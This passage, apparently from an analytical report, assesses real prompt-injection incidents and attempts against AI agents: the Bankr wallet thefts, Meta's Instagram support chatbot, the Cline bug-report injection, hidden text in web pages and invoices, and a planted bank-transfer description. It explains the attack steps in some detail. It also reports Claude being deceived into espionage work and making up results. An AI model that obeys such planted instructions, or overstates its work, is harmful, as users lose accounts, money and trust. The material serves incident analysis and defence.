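- The wallet lost money.
- Bankr's developer confirmed the main events, and the blockchain records the payment.

The case is weakest on the fourth condition, because most of the money came back and it is hard to say who lost out. The fifth is well supported for the transfer but not for the wording of the attacker's post.

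### The 14 wallets of 19 May

Fifteen days later, on 19 May 2026, Bankr halted transactions after reports that other wallets had been compromised. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and that Bankr promised to repay the affected users in full. According to early reports, addresses linked to the attacker held about $440,000, and the attacker had used the same trick that worked on Grok.

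That explanation doesn't fit well, though it was natural so soon after the first theft. The Grok trick needs an X account that will post a stranger's words on request, which chatbots do routinely but few people do. The attacker would have needed 14 such accounts or some other way of getting orders to Bankr's agent. Bankr had also restored its block on Grok by then.

Bankr's advice to the users suggests stolen keys instead. The company told them to create new recovery phrases on a clean device, cancel any standing permissions to spend, and scan their computers for malware and rogue browser extensions. These steps help someone whose credentials have leaked, but would do little about an agent that obeys planted posts. Still, the advice may have been boilerplate, since Bankr's automatic wallets are supposed to spare users from handling recovery phrases at all.

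*Delegation Without Trust* treats a stolen credential and a manipulated agent as separate threats, and an attacker can empty a wallet with either. Bankr was still investigating when it confirmed the breach, and the attacker could have gained "access" to the wallets either way. Unless evidence shows that Bankr's agent made these transfers because of something planted for it to read, the event meets neither the second nor the third condition, and the 14 wallets are better grouped with the AIXBT break-in than with the theft from Grok.

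## A support chatbot that gave away Instagram accounts

Bankr's agent accepted the name on a post as proof that the wallet's owner wanted to pay. In spring 2026, attackers exploited a similar confusion about identity at Meta, which owns Instagram. They posed as the owners of Instagram accounts, told Meta's support chatbot they were locked out, and gave it their own email addresses. The system sent them what they needed to reset the passwords. Meta told regulators that intruders may have entered the accounts of up to 20,225 people.

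### What Meta let the assistant do

Meta admitted in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that its support "hasn't always met expectations," and announced that it was testing an AI assistant on Facebook to help people recover accounts. It also said that its systems had become better at recognizing a person's usual device and location, and that people could now prove who they were with a selfie video. Attackers later faked both locations and selfies.

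In March 2026 Meta released the assistant worldwide. Meta (2026) listed actions the assistant could take by itself, including resetting passwords and updating profile settings, and Meta's product page adds changing contact information. Meta offered these actions on Facebook first and promised them for Instagram later. But it had also begun to offer the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either service, in "select cases" in the US and Canada. The attackers appear to have used this login help. Starting with login help was risky because someone who can't log in hasn't yet shown that the account is theirs.

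The March announcement also praised a separate AI system for stopping an account takeover. It had detected a login from a new location, followed by a password change and profile edits. An attacker who fakes the location removes the first of those signs.

### How the attack worked

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iran hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to make their internet connection seem to come from near the account owner's home. They then started an ordinary password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. According to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the attacker gave the code back to the chatbot, which then displayed a button for choosing a new password.

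Entering a code sent by email proves that a person can read mail at that address. If the address was already on file, that is decent evidence that the person owns the account. Here the attacker had just supplied the address, so entering the code was not evidence of ownership.

The system sometimes also asked for a selfie. MacRumors (2026) reports that attackers used AI to get past this check. They apparently made fake videos of the account owners from pictures on Instagram, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026).

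Meta gave its own explanation on 5 June in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026). Meta says locked-out users could ask the tool, called High Touch Support, to send a reset link to their email address. The system should have rejected any address that didn't belong to the account, but because of a bug in "a separate code path", it sent the link anyway.

Even with a new password, attackers could log in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta and the hackers who released the video both say that the method failed against accounts with this protection, even though the hackers had every reason to exaggerate what it could do. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that attackers bypassed two-factor authentication too, but that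 is probably wrong. According to Krebs on Security, even codes sent by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have been enough to stop them.

### Six weeks before Meta noticed

People were discussing the flaw on Telegram as early as March, according to 404 Media reporting summarized by Quartz (2026). The first hacks happened around 17 April, according to Maine's listing of the breach, cited in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Instructions spread widely on Telegram on 31 May, and Meta discovered the problem the same day, after attackers had been using the method for about six weeks.

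Meta says it switched off the tool that day and cancelled every reset link the faulty code had produced. On Monday 1 June, its spokesperson Andy Stone said the issue was resolved. The next day, more people reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels said the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. Android Authority reports that some developers believed Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the service behind it reachable. Malwarebytes cites a report of a new variant of the method that used a modified copy of the Instagram app.

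It is hard to know how much of this was true. People selling stolen accounts gain from saying that their method still works. Some of the owners who lost access on Tuesday may have been discovering an earlier theft. Others may have been locked out by Meta's own cleanup, which put every suspect account behind a security checkpoint. Meta also had a reason to announce a fix early, but in its letter, which is more specific than Stone's post, it said it had removed the faulty code from the live service.

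### Famous accounts and short names

*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the Obama White House account, silent since 2017, began to post insults about President Trump. This hack led much of the coverage but may not have involved the chatbot. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that the chatbot was used. Intruders also took over the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, and used it to compare the war in Iran to Vietnam. Other victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta.

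Political messages drew attention, but many attackers wanted usernames to sell. Collectors pay thousands of dollars for some of the short names that Instagram's earliest users claimed, such as first names and country names. MacRumors lists the developer Albert Renshaw, who owned @albert, among the victims. The hackers on Telegram said the names they had taken would resell for more than half a million dollars, though this is a seller's estimate. Internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan saw are firmer evidence of the trade, as they record username changes on more than 3,500 accounts.

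In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, some victims said they had no way to take the problem to a human.

### Counting the accounts

According to the internal documents, the attack affected about 34,000 accounts, and attackers breached 20,000 of them. The second number matches the 20,225 people that Meta reported to Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta says it counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from real owners. On the other 14,000 or so accounts, the reset may have gone through but two-factor authentication kept the attacker out, though this isn't in the published excerpts from the documents.

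The 20,225 victims probably include people outside the United States, although Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) describes them as Americans. Meta counted 30 people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, or roughly 20 per million residents. At that rate, the whole country would have about 7,000 victims. This estimate is uncertain because two small states are a poor sample, and owners of valuable accounts may cluster in places like California.

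The intruders could have read private messages, birth dates and phone numbers, but Meta said it was "unaware" of what information, if any, they had accessed.

Meta sent notices to several state attorneys general on 5 June, as breach laws require, and planned to notify users two weeks later. The coverage from that month describes no fine or lawsuit over the chatbot. ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* is a page for finding possible plaintiffs, a step that comes before filing a case. Meta was already defending a separate suit by Facebook users whom hackers had locked out. It argued in that case that its terms of service didn't contain the promises the users claimed, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims* (2026). It could make a similar argument if Instagram users sued.

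### Whether the model or its permissions failed

Stone said that some of Meta's back-end checks had failed but that the breach "wasn't due to the AI agent itself." The letter to Nebraska goes further and says the tool "worked properly."

Willison (2026) also places the problem outside the model, but criticizes Meta much more harshly. He thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection, because Meta had given a chatbot the power to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process." He advises against building a support bot that can hand over an account in one step.

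He is right about the label. The attackers made the kind of request the assistant was there to handle and lied about who they were, rather than slipping in a command it should have ignored. They were more like the bakery customer who lies about a missing cake than the one who forges a note from the owner.

Schneier expects that Meta has blocked this particular tactic, but writes that there are many others and that "they cannot be blocked as a class." He thinks the real problem is that chatbots built on language models aren't trustworthy enough for account recovery. A reader commenting as Clive Robinson supports the point about blocking by arguing that a filter has to recognize every disguise an attacker might use. If the attacker encodes a message so that the model can read it but the filter can't, the filter will let it through.

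This is a good argument against relying on filters, and the Morse code sent to Grok may have worked this way. But the Instagram attackers didn't need to disguise their request, and a check on the email address doesn't need to detect tricks, because it doesn't process the conversation. Another of Schneier's readers proposed that the reset function send mail only to addresses the owner had already secured, and that the chatbot never handle the reset codes. With both limits in place, a stranger could not get a working code by tricking the chatbot.

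If Meta had used a plain web form with one box for the username and another for an email address, and the form had lacked the same check, attackers could have taken the same accounts. With the check in place, lying to the chatbot would not have sent a reset link to a stranger. So if Meta has described the bug correctly, Willison has the better explanation of this incident, and Schneier's warning applies to the attacks that would remain after the repair.

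However, Meta's description is incomplete. A rule that sends links only to the address on file can't help owners who have lost access to that address, and they are among the people who most need account recovery. In the hackers' video, the assistant accepted a request to link a new address. Meta didn't mention linking new addresses in its letter, although its product page listed changing contact information among the things the assistant would do. If Meta intended the assistant to do this for people who were locked out, it couldn't have relied on a matching address to verify that they owned the account. If it left that decision to the language model instead, Schneier's objection applies to this incident as well.

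The letter doesn't describe the model's instructions, so outsiders can't tell which design Meta chose. The company had a motive to clear the AI of blame, since it had just introduced a customer service chatbot for other businesses. But forgetting to check an email address would be an embarrassing mistake to invent, and misleading a state attorney general would be risky, so the bug was probably real. The claim that the tool "worked properly" is harder to accept, because the tool was meant to return accounts to their owners.

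Malwarebytes calls the chatbot a confused deputy, and the term fits, since the chatbot could start account changes that the attackers had no right to make. But the term doesn't settle the dispute, because Hardy's compiler was also a confused deputy and contained no AI.

### Impostors and human support staff

According to The Next Web, human staff would have checked who was asking before changing the email address on an account. Many would have, but the same article lists bribing phone company employees among the older ways to steal usernames. The employee moves the victim's phone number to the thief's SIM card, so the thief receives the victim's login codes. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that impostors can talk human support staff into giving them access to other people's accounts, and that AI bots help just as readily.

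The clearer difference is scale. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) compares one employee who approves a fraudulent request with a system that makes the same mistake around the clock for anyone who finds the right approach. If Meta's upper bound is roughly right, attackers got into an average of about 460 accounts a day between 17 April and 31 May, though the daily number must have jumped once the instructions spread. Fooling human staff that often would take many phone calls, and some of the staff would probably start telling each other about them.

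Human support at Instagram was also slow. According to a security blog that Krebs on Security quotes, recovering a valuable account could take weeks, which frustrated owners but also slowed down thieves. Meta's assistant typically answered in under five seconds.

A fair comparison should also count the benefits of speed. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its AI agents had raised the number of people in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30 percent in 2025. But the support assistant can't account for much of the increase, because it was still being tested on Facebook when Meta first published a figure of this size, in December 2025. Meta attributed the gain to a wider set of changes to account recovery. It also called the gain "relative" and didn't say what share of people had succeeded before.

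### The case against the five conditions

The Instagram takeovers easily meet three of the five conditions for a documented case. Meta had deployed the assistant on real accounts. People lost control of their accounts, and thousands lost their usernames, which is realised harm even if the total is below 20,225. Meta's letter is a primary source, and in it the company confirms the central facts against its interest.

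Whether the AI system issued the harmful action depends on how the chatbot and the faulty software divided the work. The videos show the chatbot taking the request and sending the code, which is enough to meet the condition, just as calling a payment tool was for Freysa. Meta could reply that the chatbot only passed on an address and other software made the decision. The AI's part would then be smaller than in the Grok theft, where Bankr's agent had to read a post and turn it into a payment.

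The attackers posed as the accounts' owners and used a VPN to fake their locations, but it is less certain that they deceived the language model. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* suggests that the system used location to decide whom to help, in which case the VPN got past ordinary software before the conversation began. Nobody has published a test in which someone asked for the same change without pretending to be the owner. If the assistant would have agreed to that too, the lie in the chat made no difference and only the false location mattered. The case still meets the condition, which requires only that false content helped cause the harm, but it is better evidence of what happens when a company leaves out an identity check than of how easily a model can be deceived.

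## Hidden instructions in software projects, web pages and invoices

The people who took over Instagram accounts had to lie to Meta's assistant in a chat, but an attacker who uses indirect prompt injection doesn't need to talk to the AI. In January 2026, somebody put an instruction for an AI agent in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding tool. About three weeks later, somebody used a stolen credential to push unwanted software to Cline's users. Security companies have since found similar text aimed at payments on web pages and in fake invoices, but they haven't reported anyone losing money to it.

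### From a bug report to stolen credentials

Developers can install Cline as a code editor extension or as a command-line program, Cline CLI, which they download from npm, a public registry of software packages. The project's code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report. On 21 December 2025, Cline's team added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new report and write a first response.

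Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says two settings made this agent dangerous. One let any GitHub user trigger it by filing a report, and the other let it run any command on the temporary machine where it worked. The software also pasted each report's title directly into the agent's prompt.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and explained it in *Clinejection* (2026). An attacker could use an issue title to tell the agent that it had to install a helper program before continuing. Installing the program would run a script the attacker had chosen, which the model could not inspect first. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the program every time.

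The agent couldn't publish software itself, because its machine held no publishing credentials and it could read Cline's code but not change it. The attacker had to reach a more privileged job, and could do so through GitHub's cache, which stores files so that automated jobs don't have to download them again. All the jobs on a project's main branch share one cache. A script on the agent's machine could fill it with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put doctored ones in their place. Every night, a job that held publishing credentials built a test release from the cached files. The doctored files could copy those credentials, which also worked for ordinary releases.

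In the first step, Claude ran a stranger's program because a bug report contained instructions to do so. The later steps didn't require an AI model. The nightly job used the cache without checking it, so an attacker with any other way of running a program on the agent's machine could have done the rest. Cline described the setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access," meaning the ability to run commands.

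### The warning that leaked

Khan told Cline about the flaw privately, and the company took more than five weeks to act.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email. |
| 2 January | Khan tests the attack on a copy of the project that anyone can view. |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline and gets only a ticket number. |
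| 28 January | A stranger files a bug report on the real project with an instruction in its title. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials. |
| 10 February | Someone writes to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working Cline credentials. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all of them. |
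| 17 February | Someone publishes an altered version of Cline CLI. |

The agent no longer existed when the altered version came out, and whoever published that version used a token (a password for programs) that had leaked earlier. The last few dates make it look as though an attacker read Khan's post and got in before Cline could finish repairing the damage. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives roughly that account, with an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after publication.

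Bargury (2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*) recovered the stranger's deleted bug report from a public archive of GitHub activity. The report was 12 days older than Khan's post, and its title closely resembled those in Khan's tests. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the test copy had been public until recently. Bargury concludes, and it seems right, that the attacker had been watching Khan's activity on GitHub. So the details leaked through the tests while the private warning went unread. Publishing the flaw probably did more good than harm, since it got the agent removed in half an hour.

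The exposed token survived the cleanup because Cline's staff deleted the wrong one on 9 February. They then checked a management page on npm, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one. When Khan passed on the anonymous claim the next day, Cline replied that it had revoked everything. It later told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

### The missing link

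Cline confirms that the agent was vulnerable and that an unauthorized person used a compromised token to publish the altered version. The GitHub archive shows that a stranger planted an instruction before that version was published. Nobody has directly shown that Claude obeyed this instruction and that the token leaked as a result.

The sources differ in how firmly they connect the flaw to the theft. Cline describes only what an attacker "could" have done with the flaw. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token, and Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. Willison (2026), in a short post also called *Clinejection*, treats the connection as settled. Bargury even dates the theft to the minute the stranger filed the report. That is too early, because the credentials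 could leak only when a nightly job ran.

The circumstantial evidence is strong, though. The odd failures in the nightly jobs matched the traces left by Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate attacks on GitHub's cache. The failures began three days after the planted title appeared, and the stranger was filing and closing more test reports during those days, so the first attempts may have failed. The anonymous letter writer also claimed to have credentials for npm and OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions, and Cline's nightly jobs used both.

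Planted text very likely led to the theft, but this is an inference. The attacker's account is gone, and no published log records what Claude did when it read the title on the real project. The token could have leaked some other way, perhaps from a developer's computer. A second attacker could also have exploited the same flaw, but would have had to go through the agent too.

### Why the harm stayed mild

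The altered release, version 2.3.0, appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The program was identical to the previous version, but the attacker had added one instruction to the package to install OpenClaw, the framework that Lobstar Wilde ran on. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm for suspicious releases, flagged this one 14 minutes later, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). It stayed up for about eight hours, until Cline replaced it.

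Developers and their automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to a StepSecurity figure reported by The Hacker News (2026). That is about normal for Cline CLI, which usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week, or some 4,300 every eight hours, according to a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). Fewer than 4,000 people were probably affected, since one developer's systems can download a package many times. Microsoft's security team saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

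The update installed an unwanted agent, OpenClaw, on affected developers' machines. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the update didn't start the program's background service. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

The attacker could have done much worse. Cline's extension for code editors was a more valuable target, because Cline had announced 5 million installs and many copies update automatically. Cline properly replaced the extension's credentials on 9 February. But if the attacker stole them from the nightly jobs around the start of the month, they had about a week to send all those developers a malicious extension with access to their passwords and source code. Cline checked every release from the period and found none that it hadn't made. The attacker's choices seem to have limited the harm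 more than Cline's defenses did.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug bounty hunter demonstrating the flaw. The same account had been probing a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters, and installing a harmless program looks like a demonstration. The anonymous letter also fits, since a thief who planned to use the credentials would have had little reason to announce them. But researchers who want a bounty don't normally install software on strangers' computers. Snyk, which sells security scanners and is a partner of Cline's, quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia, who offers a more worrying explanation for the choice of OpenClaw. If attackers could send prompts to an agent already on a victim's machine, they would hardly need their own malware. Nobody has reported attackers using the installed copies of OpenClaw this way.

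The severity of the event is disputed. The official advisory rated it low, while Bargury thought the rating should have been as high as possible. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of dangerous packages, lists the release as containing "malicious code," a description that Cline rejects. The low rating is fair for what the release did to people's machines, but it doesn't reflect how much access the attacker had.

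The Cline case clearly meets three of the five conditions for a documented case. The agent was in real use. There was realised harm, because developers got software they hadn't agreed to and Cline lost control of its credentials, although nobody is known to have lost money. Cline's account is a primary source for the vulnerability and the altered release. The other two conditions, on planted content and the AI system's own action, depend on the inferred link. Even if the link holds, Claude's harmful action was to run the stranger's program, and a person published the release three weeks later. In the Grok theft, by contrast, Bankr's agent signed the payment itself. The Cline case still belongs among the documented cases because there is so little evidence for other explanations of the leaked token.

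### Attempts and incidents

The findings about payments are weaker evidence of harm. An *attempt* is text planted where AI agents may read it. It becomes an *incident* only if an agent in real use obeys the text and a real person or organization is harmed as a result. If researchers feed the text to their own agent and it obeys, that shows the attack can work on that model under those conditions, but not that it has ever worked on anyone else.

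Outsiders can rarely tell whether an attempt succeeded. A company that scans web pages or filters email can see the planted text, but whoever runs the agent holds the record of what it did after reading that text. Victims may also not notice small losses, so a lack of known victims does not prove that there are none.

The scarcity of known victims is some evidence that few exist, because the companies that publish findings about hidden instructions mostly sell protection against them and would benefit from having a victim to point to. Darktrace, one such company, acknowledged in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) that there were no more than a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection.

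### Google's search of the web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (23 April 2026) describes a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first picked out pages with typical phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of these raw matches were articles about prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then judged whether the text looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

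Many of the genuine hidden instructions were harmless. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, and others asked for extra context in AI summaries. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Many owners told AI systems not to crawl their sites, and one tried to lure AI crawlers to a page that would send text forever.

A few pages went further, with instructions for an agent to send out private data or delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought these were crude and unlikely to work, and that most came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks. It rarely found the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

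Google's report of a 32 percent rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026 drew attention. Google didn't publish the counts behind it, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it corrected for the size of the snapshots, and a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50 percent larger than one of 2 billion. The true level could be higher than Google's count, since the search would miss unusual wording and the archive leaves out most social media. A modest upward trend is plausible, but the 32 percent figure is weak evidence for it.

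Google searched pages but did not observe the agents that read them. It found only attempts, and many barely qualify as attempts. Google reports no agent that followed the instructions, no money lost and no page that asked for a payment.

Unlike a company that sells only security, Google sells AI agents, including a version of Gemini that reads people's email and documents, so it has reason to present the danger as manageable. It still predicted that attacks would grow in number and sophistication. In the same month, Gavish (2026) warned in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that engineers can't solve the problem once and for all.

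### A three-dollar license and a fake finance site

In July 2026 the cloud security company Zscaler described two sets of web pages with clearer criminal aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* begins with a site that posed as the documentation for a Python software library. Its makers had filled it with search terms so that agents looking for coding help would find it. Text positioned off the edge of the screen told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 developer license. The same claim appeared in the metadata that websites provide for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, and would receive a worthless key. Zscaler found ten GitHub projects from the same source, each linked to a similar site.

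To test this, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two older Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was involved, and Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the worst case.

It is hard to say how much the hidden text contributed. The scam also targeted human developers, who saw the same payment options on the visible page. A model may have paid because of the visible page alone, as a careless programmer might. Zscaler could have checked this by running the agents on a copy of the site without the hidden text, but it doesn't report doing so. The result does show that some models will pay a fraudulent site when nothing stops them.

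The second set of pages imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. They contained hidden text, aimed at AI models, describing the fake site as the official one that should rank first in their answers. For this test, Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the models only which sites they trusted. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site. Without the real site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown the fake page alone. An assistant that made this mistake in real use would mislead its user, but the user could lose money only after visiting the site and handing something over.

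Zscaler tested real pages in a sandbox, yet it calls the results "measurable real-world impact." It doesn't identify any agent outside the sandbox that paid. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects those payments came from earlier schemes. Card payments wouldn't show up in the wallet, so a few people or agents could have lost $3 each without leaving any public trace.

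Other accounts overstated the finding. SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, gives the impression that the payments happened outside the laboratory. An AI-generated explanation in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the harm was "realized, not just potential," and the entry counts the campaigns as an incident that caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support this. The planted pages are well documented, but no agent in real use is known to have obeyed them and no victim is known to have lost money, so the campaigns don't meet the conditions on action, cause and harm. They should count as an attempt, accompanied by a laboratory test.

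### Invoices for two kinds of reader

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a set of fraudulent emails, written for both people and AI agents, that Sublime Security noticed on 22 October 2026. The visible part was ordinary invoice fraud. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the controller's own company. They included an invoice for about $88,000 from a cybersecurity company the fraudsters impersonated, a made-up chain of earlier replies, and a 10 percent discount that was about to expire.

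The fraudsters had also written a short instruction in characters that email programs don't display but a language model may be able to read. An agent that followed it would only forward the email, with the invoice attached, to an address at the same company that appeared to belong to accounts payable. An invoice that arrives from the controller's mailbox looks like one the controller has approved, so a clerk might pay it without further questions. Grok's reply made the order to Bankr's agent look approved in much the same way.

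The plan depended on a mailbox name that the fraudsters seem to have guessed. They used an address with a plus sign in it, and mail systems that support such addresses deliver to the mailbox named before the plus. At a company without that mailbox, the forwarded email would probably have bounced.

Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognized the trick and advised the user to report it. None of these responses involved forwarding the email. Trent does not name any company whose agent obeyed the hidden text, or anyone who paid an invoice. If a financial controller paid one of these invoices after reading the visible message, that would be ordinary fraud against a person, and the hidden text would not have contributed to the loss.

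Sublime Security has a commercial interest in the subject. Its page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* advertises its detection service and lists the report on the invoices among the company's latest research. The page also uses terms unusually, calling an instruction to an agent "direct" prompt injection and reserving "indirect" for text meant to confuse a security filter. Under NIST's definitions, the instruction in the invoice emails was indirect.

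A few months earlier, most text planted in emails was meant for filters rather than agents. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection Sublime Security was seeing tried to get AI security tools to pass a bad email. In an example Sublime described from May, the attacker hid text from a harmless newsletter in a scam email to make it look respectable, but Sublime's filter caught it. Luke Wescott, a Sublime engineer, told IT Brew that attackers who hide text this way are "seeing what they can get away with." Even when the trick works, the filter only lets the email through, and a person still has to fall for the scam.

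Invisible characters don't prove that the sender had an AI model in mind. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used the same kind of characters to break up words such as "funding" so that filters would miss them. The emails with the $88,000 invoices are different because the hidden text, once decoded, is plainly a task for an agent. Earlier in October, the security company Barracuda had also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Criminals are evidently trying this on real targets, whereas most of the pages in Google's search don't show that. Whether it makes them money is unknown, and the invoice emails fail the same three conditions as Zscaler's web pages.

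### The two-cent bank transfer

In the attack on the digital bank bunq, the AI system obeyed, but the attackers were researchers. Bunq has more than 20 million customers and gives them an AI assistant that can answer questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how their security firm, Blue41, got instructions into the assistant through a payment.

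They sent €0.02 to the target account and wrote the instructions in the description field, where people normally put an invoice number or a short note. Nothing happened until the account holder asked the assistant about recent transactions. The assistant fetched the list, including the description, and passed it to the language model. The model followed the instructions and showed a message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. An attacker could have used such a message to steal the customer's login details.

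The bank already had filters against prompt injection. They easily caught a crude version of the text but missed one that Blue41 had written to look like ordinary payment data. On its own, that version gave little sign of what it would do inside the assistant.

A customer would have good reason to believe the message, because it appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions, unlike the unexpected emails claiming to come from a bank that most people have learned to distrust. Anyone who knew a customer's account number could have planted the text for two cents, without access to the customer's phone.

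The assistant moved no money in the test, and a real theft would also have required deceiving the customer. Blue41 reports no criminal attacks or customer losses, and says that it and bunq together confirmed that the repairs worked. The article is also an advertisement, as its title suggests, and Blue41 chose which details to include. Still, a firm is unlikely to invent a security flaw in a named client's product. The test meets the conditions on planted content and on the AI system's action more clearly than the Cline case does, because the researchers could watch the assistant follow the planted instructions. It doesn't meet the condition on harm, and it doesn't count as an attack on a system in real use because Blue41 ran it as a controlled demonstration.

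## Criminals who lied to the AI they were using

Some criminals have lied to AI systems that they were running themselves, unlike the people who planted text in bug reports and invoices to control somebody else's agents. In September 2025, Anthropic caught hackers using Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers told it that they were testing the targets' defenses. Claude acted on this false account of the job's purpose and did the work they wanted.

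### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic has "high confidence" in this attribution, but its report doesn't present the evidence. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them.

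For each target, a person entered a name, and the group's software divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude equipped mostly with freely available security tools. The copies looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data they found by its value as intelligence. People approved the main steps, such as starting a break-in, using stolen passwords to go deeper, and choosing which data to take. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams, so some of the intrusions may have continued after the first theft.

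Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but this figure is rough. The company inferred it from the pace and volume of requests, and doesn't explain how it weighed a person's decision to attack against an hour of scanning. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. The person's share of the total time could therefore be between 1 and 14 percent, although the person made the most important decision.

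The model was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a lot since September 2025, so the obstacle is probably smaller now.

The hackers got Claude to cooperate by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting up the work so that each piece looked harmless by itself. Anthropic describes the lie as the key. But splitting up the work hides the context without requiring a false statement, as the request to translate Morse code did with Grok. Nobody has published a test of either method without the other, so the lie may have added little once the work was in pieces.

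Anthropic says Claude carried out individual tasks without seeing the wider malicious purpose, but also that Claude kept track of operations over several days. These claims are a bit hard to reconcile. Perhaps the copies of Claude doing single tasks saw very little, while whatever coordinated them had the whole plan. If so, some copies were deceived more than others.

Outsiders can check little of this account. The report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could search for in their own records. Parts of it embarrass Anthropic, since spies used its product and the product invented results. But the account also serves the company's interests, because the report argues that defenders need models like Claude, and a spying operation run largely by Claude makes the product look powerful. The 80 to 90 percent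 figure deserves less trust than the basic story, which is probably right because Anthropic has the account records and says it informed the authorities and the affected organizations, who could contradict it.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

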